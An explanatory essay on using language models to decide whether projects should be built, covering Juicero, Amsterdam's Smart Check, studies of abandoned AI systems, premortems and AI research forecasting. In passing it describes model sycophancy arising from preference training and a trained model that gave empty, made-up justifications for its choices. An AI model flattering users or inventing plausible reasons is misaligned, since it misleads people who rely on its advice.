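# Using AI systems to decide what should not be built at all

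## The decision whether to build, and how it differs from checking the work

Organisations often start building a product, a piece of software or a research programme because a team has an idea and a budget, without explicitly deciding whether it should exist. Companies, public agencies and research groups can now ask a language model to help with that decision. Many already use language models to write and check work in progress, but a model that does this well may not be good at judging whether the work should be done at all.

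The juice press that the American start-up Juicero launched in 2016 shows the difference between checking whether a product works and deciding whether to build it. The company raised $120 million, and its $400 machine pressed packs of fruit and vegetables with four tons of force, according to Fortune (2017). The machine worked, and Hackaday (2017), covering a teardown by the product designer Ben Einstein, called it "a marvel of technology" with far more engineering than the job needed. But Bloomberg reporters found that people could squeeze the packs just as well by hand. Juicero shut down in September 2017, and Fortune (2017) reported that its chief executive, Jeff Dunn, had told employees that hand-squeezing was "something we always knew about". Testing the motor or the press plates would not have revealed that customers did not need the machine.

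Project-level critique means judging whether a system, feature or line of research should exist. An execution check takes the project as given and tests whether the work is correct, such as whether the code runs, the proof holds or the experiment is sound. Software engineers make a similar distinction between verification ("Am I building the product right?") and validation ("Am I building the right product?"), which course slides from UC Irvine trace to a 1984 article by Barry Boehm. Validation is narrower than its slogan suggests, because Boehm formally defines it as comparing finished software with its requirements, which someone has already chosen by then. Juicero's press would have passed validation if the requirement had been to press the packs.

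### Grounds for stopping

There are at least five reasons to stop a project: it will not work, it costs more than it is worth, it solves the wrong problem, it does harm, or nobody with the authority to approve it has done so. Some of these are forecasts that events can prove right or wrong, while others are value judgements that more data will not settle.

Researchers in human–computer interaction raised several of these reasons not to build well before language models. In 2011 Baumer and Silberman, in *When the Implication Is Not to Design (Technology)*, proposed three questions for designers. Would a low-tech approach, or no technology, work equally well? Might the technology cause more harm than the situation it is meant to improve? Does it solve a version of the problem that suits a computer instead of the actual one? One of their examples was a proposal to map a garden's warm and cool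 spots with temperature sensors, when a gardener could ask the neighbours.

Amsterdam's Smart Check, an algorithm for picking out welfare applications that investigators should examine more closely, drew objections on all five grounds. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) follows the project from the start of its design in 2019 to its closure. Staff tested the model for bias, found that it wrongly flagged applicants of non-Western nationality nearly twice as often as Western ones, and reweighted the training data until Dutch and non-Dutch applicants ran an equal risk of being wrongly flagged. The consulting firm Deloitte and the city's data protection officer approved the project, and the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry lists three impact assessments. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the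 city informally, agreed that officials had used every responsible-AI tool but still called the project "fundamentally a bad idea".

Any claim that such a system will work is a forecast, and in this case the forecast was wrong. In internal tests, the model had been 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city then ran nearly 1,600 applications through it in a live pilot, which openresearch.amsterdam dates from April to August 2023. The model flagged more people than the city had intended and was no better than a caseworker at finding the applications that needed scrutiny. It was also biased again, this time against women and Dutch nationals.

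Deciding whether a system is worth its cost takes both a forecast and a judgment about what matters. Officials projected that Smart Check would save €2.4 million a year and estimated that they had spent about €535,000 on it, so it would have paid for itself quickly if it had worked. But council member Elisabeth IJmker raised the question of what else the money could have bought, such as staff to contact residents in person. Comparing those uses requires deciding how much each one matters.

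The objection that a system solves the wrong problem rests mostly on values. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. Some facts are relevant to that question. For example, an advisory council of benefit recipients and advocates estimated that around 3% of applications were fraudulent. But even a perfectly accurate forecast would not settle whether the city should look for fraud or for people missing out on welfare.

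Assessing harm also requires both a forecast of how many people a system will wrongly flag and a value judgement about how many wrongful investigations a city may accept and who should bear them. Amsterdam chose to define fairness as an equal burden of wrongful investigations across groups. Other mathematical definitions of fairness conflict with that one, so a bias test could only show whether the model met the standard that officials had picked.

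An organisation's rules determine who has the authority to decide whether to build, though people can dispute those rules. The advisory council asked the city to discontinue Smart Check in March 2022 but could not require it to. Elected council members heard about the pilot only in the month it was due to start. Tech Policy Press describes a plainer gap, in which Palantir donated software to a US city and the gift bypassed the usual debate and approval because the city paid nothing. Key officials did not know about the partnership. An adviser that reads only the project proposal has little chance of catching such a gap.

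### Why organisations drop AI systems

Organisations seldom publish accounts of what they did not build, so it is hard to establish how often each ground decides a real case. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) is the most direct attempt to do so for AI systems. It defines non-development as an organisation's decision not to build a proposed system, and abandonment as its decision to stop building or using one. Neither is good or bad in itself. Abandonment can prevent a useless or unethical system, but it can also end a well-designed one that ran into practical trouble.

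Chappidi and Singh reviewed academic papers, journalism, industry reports and material from civil society groups. Their initial searches found 48 relevant sources, citations in those led to another 32, and searches on each emerging category added 80. They sorted the reasons they found into six categories, then looked for the same reasons in 91 abandoned systems from a public database of AI incidents and 17 projects that practitioners described in a survey.

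| Category | Examples | Incident cases (of 91) | Survey cases (of 17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | Discrimination, loss of privacy, misuse | 81 | 3 |
| Stakeholder feedback | Objections from users, employees or campaigners | 45 | 8 |
| Legal and regulatory concerns | Data protection, liability | 37 | 1 |
| Development lifecycle challenges | Poor data, a target nobody can measure, weak performance | 23 | 14 |
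| Organisational dynamics | Changed priorities, no sponsor among leaders | 10 | 9 |
| Resource constraints | Money, computing power, expertise, time | 4 | 9 |

A case can count under several categories. For the incident cases, the totals in the paper's text differ from those in the table in four of the six rows. The largest gap is in organisational dynamics, with 3 cases in the text and 10 in the table.

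The two columns differ so much largely because of where the cases came from. The incident database, which held 2,109 entries in October 2025, records harms and controversies that have become public, so its abandoned systems had ethical problems, and 77 of the 91 had already been deployed. The survey included projects that journalists would not have covered. Some of the 28 practitioners with relevant roles described projects their organisation had dropped (12 cases) or projects that went ahead although the respondent thought they should have stopped (5 cases). Six of the 12 dropped projects ended while people were still defining the problem or collecting data.

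In the survey cases, the reasons were mostly mundane. Teams could not get reliable labels for their data, leaders lost interest, or buying an existing tool was easier. One team realised only at the evaluation stage that a colleague's favoured method was neither rigorous nor likely to interest other researchers. The stated reason could be money even when critics had raised ethical objections. After complaints that Stanford's language model Alpaca produced misinformation, the university's spokesperson cited only the cost of keeping it running.

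Seventeen cases from volunteers cannot show how common each reason is across the industry, and the survey column mixes dropped projects with ones that survived. The survey does show that ethical review covers only part of the decision. An AI adviser that screens proposals for discrimination and privacy would have found nothing to flag in most of these projects. It would also have needed facts that proposals seldom include, such as whether a senior manager still backs the idea.

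Most respondents reported no formal process for deciding whether to proceed, and published guidance offers little help. Kawakami, Coston and colleagues (2024) observed in *The Situate AI Guidebook* that most toolkits for responsible AI assume someone has already decided to build. They worked with 32 people from public agencies and community groups to write 132 questions to discuss before that decision, about topics from a tool's purpose to the limits of its data. They wanted this discussion early because teams grow reluctant to consider alternatives once they have invested in an idea.

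Good questions still have to reach someone who can act on the answers. In *Studying Up Public Sector AI* (Kawakami, Coston and colleagues, 2024), 16 leaders, developers and frontline staff at three US public agencies described how they made such decisions. They faced pressure from courts, contracts and colleagues. One city noticed that a vendor's road-assessment tool was favouring wealthy neighbourhoods, but when it asked for an explanation, it was told the information was proprietary.

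Outside pressure to stop using a system usually comes late. In *The Fall of an Algorithm*, Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024) traced 40 campaigns against algorithms, 24 of which had ended with the algorithm abandoned by the time they wrote. Typically somebody discovers a harm, gathers evidence and publicises it, then argues with the owner until the owner decides what to do. In Arkansas, an algorithm cut the home-care hours of people on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. The state took three years to abandon it, and did so only after a court ruled against it. Owners can often respond to such criticism by offering to repair the system, which keeps the discussion on how well it runs rather than whether it should exist.

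### A decision rule and its two errors

The simplest rule for the decision is to proceed if the probability of success multiplied by the value of success exceeds the cost:

p × V > C

Suppose a feature would cost €150,000 to build and would be worth €1,000,000 if it worked. The break-even probability is the cost divided by the value, or 15%. With a 20% chance of success, the expected value is €200,000 and the project should go ahead. If an adviser persuades the team that the chance is really 10%, the expected value falls to €100,000 and the project should stop. Since the plan will probably fail in either case, recognizing that doesn't settle the decision. The adviser has to tell a 20% chance from a 10% chance, which is much harder.

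The rule counts expected harm as a further cost. If the feature also carried a 5% chance of doing €2,000,000 of damage, the expected damage would be €100,000, and even the more optimistic version would have an expected net loss of €50,000. The arithmetic hides some of the difficulty, because V is a value judgement written as a number and the rule treats one group's gain and another group's loss as interchangeable. The rule also leaves out who has the authority to approve a project, so a project can pass it and still need someone else's approval.

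The decision can go wrong in two ways. A false go lets a project proceed that should have been halted, and a false stop halts a project that would have been worth doing. Michigan's unemployment agency made a false go with MiDAS, a fraud-detection system. Kawakami and colleagues note that it ran for more than two years before the agency realised that over 90% of its fraud flags were false.

Wrongly stopping a project, unlike wrongly going ahead with one, leaves almost no evidence, because a project that never runs has no result to compare with the prediction. One manager told Kawakami and colleagues about a risk-scoring tool for child-welfare cases that the manager's agency had built but never deployed, after a director objected. The director, who had been a teenage parent from a minority group, doubted that the tool would have helped in her own case. The manager was sure that it would have,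 by scoring her as low risk. Nobody can find out what it would have done for the families it never scored. A similar disagreement over Smart Check remains unresolved. Its team wanted about 12 more months to refine the model, but the alderman in charge ended the pilot in November 2023, and the city went back to relying on caseworkers' decisions, which its own analysis had found to be biased.

The gap makes it hard to score an adviser accurately. Imagine one that reviews 100 proposals and stops 60. Of the 40 that proceed, 10 succeed. The organisation can count the 30 failures, though not all of them were mistaken approvals, since a risk worth taking often fails. It doesn't know how the other 60 would have turned out. The adviser may have stopped 60 hopeless projects or dozens of good ones, and the record would look the same. A very harsh adviser can therefore have a spotless record. A funder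 that uses AI to screen grant applications faces the same problem, unless it pays for some of the rejected projects anyway to see how they turn out.

Missing outcomes also affect how a language model learns to give advice. Developers first train the model to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous body of writing, which teaches it what criticism of a project usually looks like. People then compare alternative answers to a request, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and developers train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. When the task is to check execution, developers can also use a stricter signal, because a computer can run the code or verify the proof. Advice to drop a project rarely gets such a test, so training depends on whether people liked the advice, and people with a plan tend to like hearing that it is good.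 This is one source of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, praise or comply with the user more than the facts warrant.

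## Premortems: imagining that the project has failed

People who doubt a project often keep quiet while there is still time to change it. A premortem is an exercise that draws out those doubts. Gary Klein described the standard version in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007). After a team is briefed on the plan, the leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down every reason they can think of, especially those they would normally leave out for fear of being impolitic. They then take turns reading out one reason each, starting with the project manager, until all the reasons have been recorded. Afterwards, the project manager reviews the list for ways to strengthen the plan. Teams can also give the exercise to a language model, which will list reasons for failure in seconds.

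The exercise could work in two ways. It may help people imagine more reasons for failure, because they treat the failure as a fact instead of asking what might go wrong. It may also make criticism socially safer, because once the leader has declared that the project failed, a person who explains why is doing the exercise well and can't easily be accused of disloyalty. McDermott (2023) remembered a meeting that Klein had run about twenty years earlier, when McDermott was a new graduate who had been taking notes. After Klein asked why the project had failed, McDermott felt pressure to say something insightful in order to belong in the room.

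In Klein's own examples, people mostly share what they already knew. In a session about software for planning military air campaigns, a team member who had sat silently through a long kickoff meeting pointed out that an algorithm would take hours to run on some of the laptops in the field. He argued that the project was impractical unless somebody found a workaround. The algorithm's developers already had a much faster shortcut, but they had been reluctant to mention it. In another session, a senior executive said that a research project had "failed" because the team ran out of time to prepare a business case before a corporate review. Nobody had brought up time limits during the 90-minute kickoff.

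Both teams repaired their plans and carried on, as Klein intended. He wanted a project to be "improved rather than autopsied", and his steps do not include asking whether to drop it. A team that wants a project-level critique has to add that question. Some of the reasons a premortem produces would support stopping. At one large company, an executive suggested that a billion-dollar environmental project had failed because interest waned when the chief executive retired. Improving the design can't do much about that, and loss of interest among leaders also ended some of the real AI projects in Chappidi and Singh's survey.

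### More reasons, and whether they are better

Klein cited only one study for the method, published in 1989 by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. Collins points out in *The premortem*, a review of the evidence, that people in the study who imagined an event as certain gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who imagined that it might occur. The researchers did not assess the quality of those reasons. A team that would have listed ten reasons might therefore list thirteen, and the three extra ones could be trivial or wrong. Klein, however, summarised the study as showing that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for it. That claim has spread widely, including to a management textbook from Saylor Academy.

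The best evidence on quality comes from a 2016 experiment by Gallop, Willy and Bischoff, which Collins describes. They recruited 101 experienced programme managers and engineers, put them in teams of four to six, and trained each team in either brainstorming or the premortem. Every team then had 45 minutes to find risks in the same plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously used only a contact fuse. A panel of senior academics scored the results without knowing which method each team had used. The premortem teams found more risks that the panel rated as both creative and plausible, and proposed more effective changes to the plan. They were also better at spotting the rare, potentially catastrophic risks that people had missed in the historical case behind the exercise.

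This is a good result for the method, because the panel could compare the lists with a real historical case. But it is only one case, and a plausible risk may be too unlikely to justify stopping a project. The teams' task was to improve the torpedo plan, so the experiment could not show whether they would have recognised a torpedo that should not be built.

The premortem's advantage also depends on what it is compared with, because simply asking people to describe the worst-case scenario can work about as well. Peabody (2017) compared the two methods in *Improving Planning*, a master's thesis at Michigan Technological University. In a laboratory study, 72 people used one method or the other to evaluate their group's plan for an engineering task. The methods produced similar numbers of solutions and of reasons the plan might fail, although the reasons fell into different categories. In a further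 experiment with 82 people and a more complex, unfamiliar plan, the premortem produced more reasons.

### Lower confidence is not a better decision

Most experiments on premortems have measured confidence. In 2010 Veinott, Klein and Wiggins had 178 university students assess a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu epidemic under five conditions. According to Collins, students who imagined that the plan had already failed lost about twice as much confidence in it as students who listed pros and cons, or cons alone. This suggests that assuming failure lowers confidence more than just listing problems does. When the students then proposed solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group. A team should therefore probably consider whether to stop a project before it starts proposing solutions.

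In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott tested the same idea at Michigan Tech with a plan closer to the students' lives. Each student imagined receiving an email about a possible security breach, with five days to change a password or lose access to the university network. The 53 participants rated their confidence in the plan from 0 to 100, then either imagined that it had failed, imagined that it had succeeded, or did an unrelated task. Confidence fell more in the group that imagined failure than in the other two, a large effect by the usual standards of psychology (d = 0.81).

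In a second experiment, Keysor and colleagues had 43 students do a premortem alone or in groups, and found no significant difference in confidence. If premortems worked mainly by giving people permission to speak, we might expect confidence to change more in groups. But with so few students, the experiment could easily have missed a difference. The students also weren't criticising a manager's favourite project, and had little reason to hide doubts about an imaginary email. None of these experiments really tests the social mechanism, which Klein's stories illustrate best.

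The largest set of studies, reported in *Problems with Premortems* by Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, had less favorable results. In three preregistered studies and a pilot, 2,345 participants predicted the results of basketball playoffs (937 people) or fantasy football (708), set themselves a health goal (615), or estimated how many anagrams they would solve (85). Some then did a premortem, while others imagined success, imagined an outcome without being told whether it was good or bad, or were not asked to imagine anything. The premortem lowered confidence, especially compared with imagining success, and made people more likely to blame their imagined failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather. It made no difference to whether they acted to improve their results, for example by doing research or updating a prediction.

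An outside cause, such as a regulator that is likely to forbid the project, can be a good reason to drop it. Gandhi and colleagues worry that people choose such causes to protect themselves. A founder who blames an imagined failure on the economy avoids asking whether anybody wants the product. However, their participants were working on personal predictions and goals, and colleagues in an organisation can challenge an excuse that someone working alone would accept.

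A premortem can lower a team's confidence for good reasons without improving its decision. Take two proposals like the €150,000 feature in the previous section, which had a break-even probability of 15%. Suppose their true chances of success are 20% and 10%, but the team starts out believing that both have a 40% chance. If a premortem lowers both estimates to 25%, the team still builds both. If it lowers both to 12%, the team drops both, which avoids the weak proposal but loses the strong one. In each case the estimates are closer to the truth, but the team is no better at telling the two proposals apart. The premortem improves the choice only if it lowers the estimate for the weak proposal more than for the strong one.

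Peabody came closer to measuring results in a field experiment in which 52 army cadets, working in teams, completed six exercises under time pressure. They used a premortem for half of the exercises and a standard military method of checking plans for the rest. With the premortem, the teams committed fewer fouls and got stuck on one approach less often, without taking longer to plan or carry out the task. *Premortem light* (2016), which appears to be an earlier report on the same experiment with 48 cadets, also found better plans and fewer errors. However, the cadets had to carry out every exercise, so the premortem served as an execution check that helped them do the tasks better.

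None of these experiments measured how many bad projects a premortem stopped, or how many good ones. A suitable test would give teams old proposals, some that had succeeded and some that had failed, and compare which ones they rejected with and without a premortem. Much of the favourable evidence comes from Klein or from Elizabeth Veinott's group at Michigan Tech, so tests by other researchers would be especially useful.

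False stops are also a practical concern. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who have run premortems in government, warned that participants can use them to water down a plan or to drag out the process in a futile effort to remove all risk. They noted that a very low-risk plan may have little or no upside. They also worried that news of the exercise could leak and weaken support for a strategy, so they held theirs within a trusted group and kept no written record.

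### What carries over to a language model

A language model can do the imaginative part of a premortem. If the prompt says that the project has failed, the model will produce reasons. But it has no private doubts to voice. In Klein's example, one team member knew that the laptops were slow, and the developers had the shortcut. A model that had read only the plan might have listed "the software runs too slowly" among twenty other risks, but someone who knew the field equipment would still have had to recognise that this one was real.

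A model's sycophancy does resemble reticence, though, so asking for a premortem may help by making criticism the task. But the user has told the model that the project failed, so it will probably write a convincing account of failure whether the project is good or bad. Such an account is therefore not evidence that the team should stop.

No published experiment seems to have tested whether AI-written premortems lead people to drop the right projects. The closest to a direct test is a case study in *Adaptive Planning* by Veinott and Lehman (2024), who compared students' evaluation of a plan with GPT-4's. The comparison was qualitative, and they described it as a first step. It is useful to know how similar the two sets of reasons are, but that doesn't establish which reasons are right or what anyone should do about them.

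Developers have also built a related exercise into AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps. In *PreFlect* (2026), an agent reviews its plan before acting. Following its prompt, the agent identifies at most two critical errors that would cause failure, then revises the plan. One of the prompt's core principles is "Maximize Task Success". Because the review is meant to help the agent complete its task, the agent could avoid many mistakes and still carry out a task that was not worth doing.

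Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tested whether a premortem prompt makes a model's judgement more accurate, though on public events rather than projects. They gave four models from 2024 a set of 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the company X would declare bankruptcy that year, and compared 37 prompts with a plain request for a probability. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The four models averaged between 0.208 and 0.227.

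The premortem prompt improved the score by an estimated 0.008, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.77 after correcting for the number of prompts). A simpler analysis gave a slightly larger improvement, which was also not significant after correction. In a second study, which added two reasoning models, Schoenegger and colleagues combined the premortem with a prompt about hypothetical scenarios. Accuracy was very slightly worse than with the plain request, but again the difference was not significant.

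The premortem prompt didn't make the models more pessimistic either. Their average forecast was 46.9% with it and 45.3% without it, whereas people in the experiments on plans became less confident. But Schoenegger and colleagues included the premortem in a longer prompt that asked the model to imagine both that the event had definitely occurred and that it definitely had not, while Klein's teams imagine only failure. Newer models might also respond differently. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that adding the word "premortem" to a prompt improves a forecast.

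### Whether models can name what their judgement depends on

A premortem is most useful when it identifies the few uncertain facts that would change the decision, so that a team can check them before spending money. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can identify such facts for their own forecasts. It defined a crux as a factual question on which repeated runs of a model disagree, and whose answer could have changed the conclusion. For example, if some forecasts of an airline's bankruptcy assume it can pay its debts and others assume it can't, whether it can pay is a crux.

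Reber and colleagues used 59 games in an American college basketball tournament and 15 events from the forecasting site Metaculus. A model made nine separate forecasts for each game and about 30 for each event. The researchers made one list of cruxes by asking a model in advance where the forecasts would disagree, and another by having a model compare the finished forecasts in pairs and extract the facts on which they disagreed. They then took up to 25 questions from each list, grouped those with the same meaning, and calculated the share of groups that contained questions from both lists.

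Some overlap would occur even if the model had no insight, so they also shuffled the labels "predicted" and "discovered" at random among the same questions. In the basketball games, 13.4% of the groups contained both kinds of question, compared with 39.2% after shuffling. For the Metaculus events, the figures were 39.9% and 70.9%. The overlap was below chance because predicted questions tended to be grouped with one another rather than with discovered ones.

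For example, before Iowa State played Kentucky, the model predicted that a crux would be whether free throws were decisive, but the finished forecasts differed on more specific facts, such as how many turnovers Iowa State had forced in an earlier game. The model had the same scouting reports for both tasks, so missing information doesn't explain this mismatch. It may explain part of the gap for the Metaculus events, where the forecasting model searched the web and the predicting model had only the question.

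Vague wording also explains some of the gap, but not all. When Reber and colleagues asked for more specific questions in the basketball test, the share of predicted questions that stated a value rose from 32% to 97%. The questions became more precise but no closer to the facts on which the model's forecasts differed. The overlap stayed at about 17%, while the chance level fell from about 42% to 33%.

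For the Metaculus events, Reber and colleagues used eleven prompts to predict the cruxes, including a plain question, an argument for each side, a scripted debate and a premortem. For the premortem, they asked the model to imagine that the consensus forecast had turned out badly wrong, first because it was too high and then because it was too low, and to work back to the facts that forecasters had misjudged. They pooled the answers to all eleven prompts and gave no separate result for each, so it is not possible to tell from the published figures whether the premortem did better or worse than the others. The basketball test used five different prompts, none of them a premortem.

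The study has other limits that matter for decisions about projects. It counts every crux equally, so the model could have missed many minor questions and still named the one that mattered most. It relied mostly on small, cheap models. And the project may not depend on a question just because a model's forecasts differ on it, since all the forecasts might share the same mistaken assumption. CruxBench, a 2026 benchmark by Dai and colleagues that Reber and colleagues summarise, avoids that last problem by using prediction markets. Eight models each named one question whose answer should be informative about a larger one, and the benchmark scored it by how far the market moved around the time the answer arrived. The best model scored 0.016 bits of information, compared with 0.007 for a baseline that picked the time at random and 0.129 for the best possible moment, chosen with hindsight.

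For a team that wants to use a model anyway, Reber and colleagues' results favour having it assess the proposal in full several times and then comparing the assessments. Even a single finished forecast was a better guide than asking in advance, though it did no better than chance. The cruxes from one basketball forecast overlapped with those from the rest by 18.8%, against a chance level of 25.1%, and for Metaculus the overlap was about at chance. Comparing all the forecasts for a game cost an estimated six to eight cents, which is little for a decision worth thousands of euros. If half the assessments of a new product assume that hospitals will share their data and the other half describe this as doubtful, the team knows to contact the hospitals first. Reber and colleagues have not yet tested the method on plans, which are harder to compare than forecasts because they lack a single probability,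 or tested whether people decide better when they see the cruxes.

### Using a model to draw out what people know

People working on a project often know facts that could stop it, so it matters whether a model gets them to talk to each other or replaces that conversation. Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, had nearly 300 managers and executives forecast the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia. Those who consulted ChatGPT became more optimistic and made worse forecasts than before, while those who discussed the question with peers became more cautious and improved. Forecasting one share price over one period is a narrow test, but the shift towards optimism is the opposite of what a premortem is meant to produce.

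Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) studied the model as a facilitator instead, in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*. They put 414 people into 138 groups of three and asked each group to choose, by text chat, the best of three candidates for a faculty post. Everyone saw four facts about each candidate, and each member also saw two that the others couldn't. The members' separate information pointed to different candidates, so a group could reliably find the right one only by pooling what its members knew. Groups usually do this badly because they keep returning to the facts everyone already has.

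In two thirds of the groups, a language model followed the chat and decided after each new message whether to intervene. It could summarise the discussion, prompt a member who had gone quiet, or play devil's advocate by raising an alternative when the group seemed to be agreeing too quickly. It didn't know the candidates' ratings, so it couldn't supply the answer. All three members chose the right candidate in 15 of the 46 groups without the model (32.6%). They did so in 26 of the 46 groups where the model wrote to each member privately (56.5%), and in the same number where it addressed the whole group.

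The experiment supports using AI to help people share what they already know, which doesn't require the model to identify a project's flaws itself. Groups with a shared facilitator revealed an average of 2.3 privately held facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 in groups with no facilitator. Groups whose facilitator sent private messages averaged 1.9, which was not a significant increase. Better sharing probably doesn't fully explain the facilitated groups' greater success, because success required a unanimous choice and members of groups with either kind of facilitator also agreed more often. Córdova and colleagues tested the summaries, prompts and devil's advocacy only together, so how much the objections contributed to the improvement is unknown.

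Choosing a candidate also differs from deciding whether to build something. The task had a right answer, "none of them" was not an option, and members earned a bonus if the whole group picked the best candidate. They had no manager to fear, and failed to share facts because the conversation moved on before they mentioned them. An engineer who thinks the director's project is pointless has a stronger motive to keep quiet, and may be no more willing to say so to a company chatbot than in a meeting. A chat assistant also normally keeps a written record, which Miller and Rosenblum avoided in their premortems partly because it could leak.

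## Forecasting which ideas will work

A team that has listed the ways its project could fail still has to estimate how likely it is to succeed. Without a reasonable estimate, the team can't usefully compare the project's expected value with its cost. Researchers have mostly tested language models' forecasts on machine-learning experiments, because these produce a score and a laboratory can run hundreds of them. In some tests the model reads descriptions of two ideas and picks the better one, and in others it predicts an idea's score. The researchers then compare the forecast with the measured result, which the model hasn't seen.

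### Choosing between two research ideas

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of ideas and their results from papers at AI conferences. Each pair came with a research goal and a set of benchmarks, standard tests that produce a score. A pair might be two methods of jailbreaking a language model, or getting it to ignore its safety training. The idea that won on more benchmarks counted as the better one. Student annotators checked the test pairs against the original papers, leaving 1,585 pairs. At least one idea in each pair was published after June 1, 2024, the cutoff date for the training data of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, so that data could not have included the result of the comparison.

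Without special training, GPT-4.1 chose correctly for about 52% of the pairs, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did little better. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose to 77% after Wen and colleagues trained it on 6,000 older pairs with known winners and gave it a tool that finds and summarises related papers.

Wen and colleagues describe the untrained models as no better than random guessing, but the score expected from guessing depends on how a model guesses. They gave the model each pair of ideas twice, with the order swapped, and gave credit only if it picked the right idea both times. A model that guessed afresh each time would score 25%, and it would score 50% only if it picked an idea at random and kept that choice after the swap. The untrained models may therefore have predicted slightly better than the description suggests.

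To compare the trained system with people, Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. Five of them judged each of 45 pairs in their own area, spending about nine minutes per pair. The majority verdict was right for 48.9% of the pairs (22 of 45), while the trained system was right for 64.4% (29 of 45). Even selecting the best-scoring expert on each topic after the fact raised the experts' accuracy to only 60%. The system was also scored under the stricter rule, since the experts judged each pair only once. But with 45 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the system's accuracy runs from about 50% to 77%, so the size of its lead is uncertain.

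The experts often wrongly favoured ideas that used complicated mathematics but did not work, and the system mostly avoided this mistake. It also remained accurate when Wen and colleagues added the name of a famous laboratory to the description of the losing idea. They then had a language model propose hundreds of other shortcuts the system might be using, such as a preference for more specialised ideas. On the pairs where following a shortcut would give the wrong answer, accuracy averaged 68.5%, which is lower than 77%. The system was still clearly doing more than rewarding impressive descriptions.

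Researchers seldom write up methods that failed, so published papers overrepresent methods that worked. Wen and colleagues therefore also tested the system on 35 unpublished ideas, about half of them AI-generated, which had each taken researchers an average of 103 hours to carry out. They compared each idea with an existing method, which is close to the choice a team faces when it considers replacing something that already works. After they removed ties, the system was right for 21 of 33 pairs, or 63.6%. This is encouraging, but random guessing could fairly easily do as well. The figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how many of the new ideas beat the existing method, because if most of them failed, a system that rejected every new idea would also have scored well.

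The most accurate version of the system gives a verdict without an explanation. When Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to write out its reasoning first, using examples of its own reasoning that had led to correct answers, accuracy dropped to 48%. Without an explanation, a team cannot check whether the verdict rests on an assumption the team knows to be false.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, May 2026) showed that a much smaller model can learn the task. The researchers built 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards, which rank methods by their score on a benchmark, and used them to train an open model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Training raised its accuracy from about 20% to 77.1% under the same strict scoring rule. OpenAI's GPT-5, without special training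 for the task, scored 61.1%.

The small model lost its lead when tested on unfamiliar fields. Mule and colleagues made another 705 pairs using papers from 2024 onwards in fields outside language processing, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules. The small model scored 45.7% on these and GPT-5 scored 46.0%. The best of the other versions that the team trained reached 49.1%. In the main test, the training and test ideas had come from the same leaderboards and the same years, so the model had already learned how well many of the rival methods performed. That knowledge is useful in an established field, but a proposal to build something new may have few close rivals to learn from. The method transferred better to Wen and colleagues' pairs, where the best version scored 67.5%.

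Mule and colleagues also trained versions to explain their choices, and these were right for about 71% of the pairs in the main test. As training went on, one of them increasingly gave empty justifications, such as that an idea was "more recent" when the descriptions contained no dates. Training had rewarded the right answer even when the reason given only looked plausible.

### Predicting how much an idea will help

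Picking the better of two ideas does not show that either is worth the effort. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) instead had models predict the score that an idea would produce. They used eight past competitions from Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning contests. The tasks included identifying dog breeds in photographs and predicting taxi fares in New York. For each task, they started with a working program of middling quality, and three models each proposed and implemented 12 changes to it, for 288 ideas in total. In one case, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 proposed adding a second model to a program that identifies who wrote a horror story, then averaging the two sets of predictions. This reduced the program's error from 0.432 to 0.361.

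Bansal and colleagues wanted bad ideas as well as good ones, so in half of their prompts they asked for a change that a competent researcher might suggest but that would probably make the score worse. After dropping 19 ideas because of failed runs or unusable predictions, they had 269 left. They gave five models the task, the existing code and its score, the idea, and the code that implemented it, and asked them to predict the new score. To compare tasks with different units, they divided every change by σ, the standard deviation of the actual score changes on that task. A change of +1σ is therefore an improvement about as large as the typical variation in results on that task.

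They measured how well the predictions tracked the results with R², which is 1 if the predictions and results fall exactly on a sloping line and 0 if they have no linear relationship. They also reported the slope of the line that gives the average prediction for each actual result. The last column of the table is calculated from these two figures, as explained below.

| Model | R² | Direction right | Slope | Average result for each +1σ predicted |
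|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | 0.61 | +0.80σ |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 0.57 | +0.72σ |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 0.56 | +0.68σ |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | 0.25 | +0.72σ |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 0.21 | +0.62σ |

Getting the direction right for 82% of the ideas is a good result, because roughly 43% of the ideas improved the score, and an adviser that rejected every idea would have been right about 57% of the time. On the ideas that mattered, the models did better than the 82% to 69% range suggests, because many of their mistakes were on changes too small to distinguish from noise.

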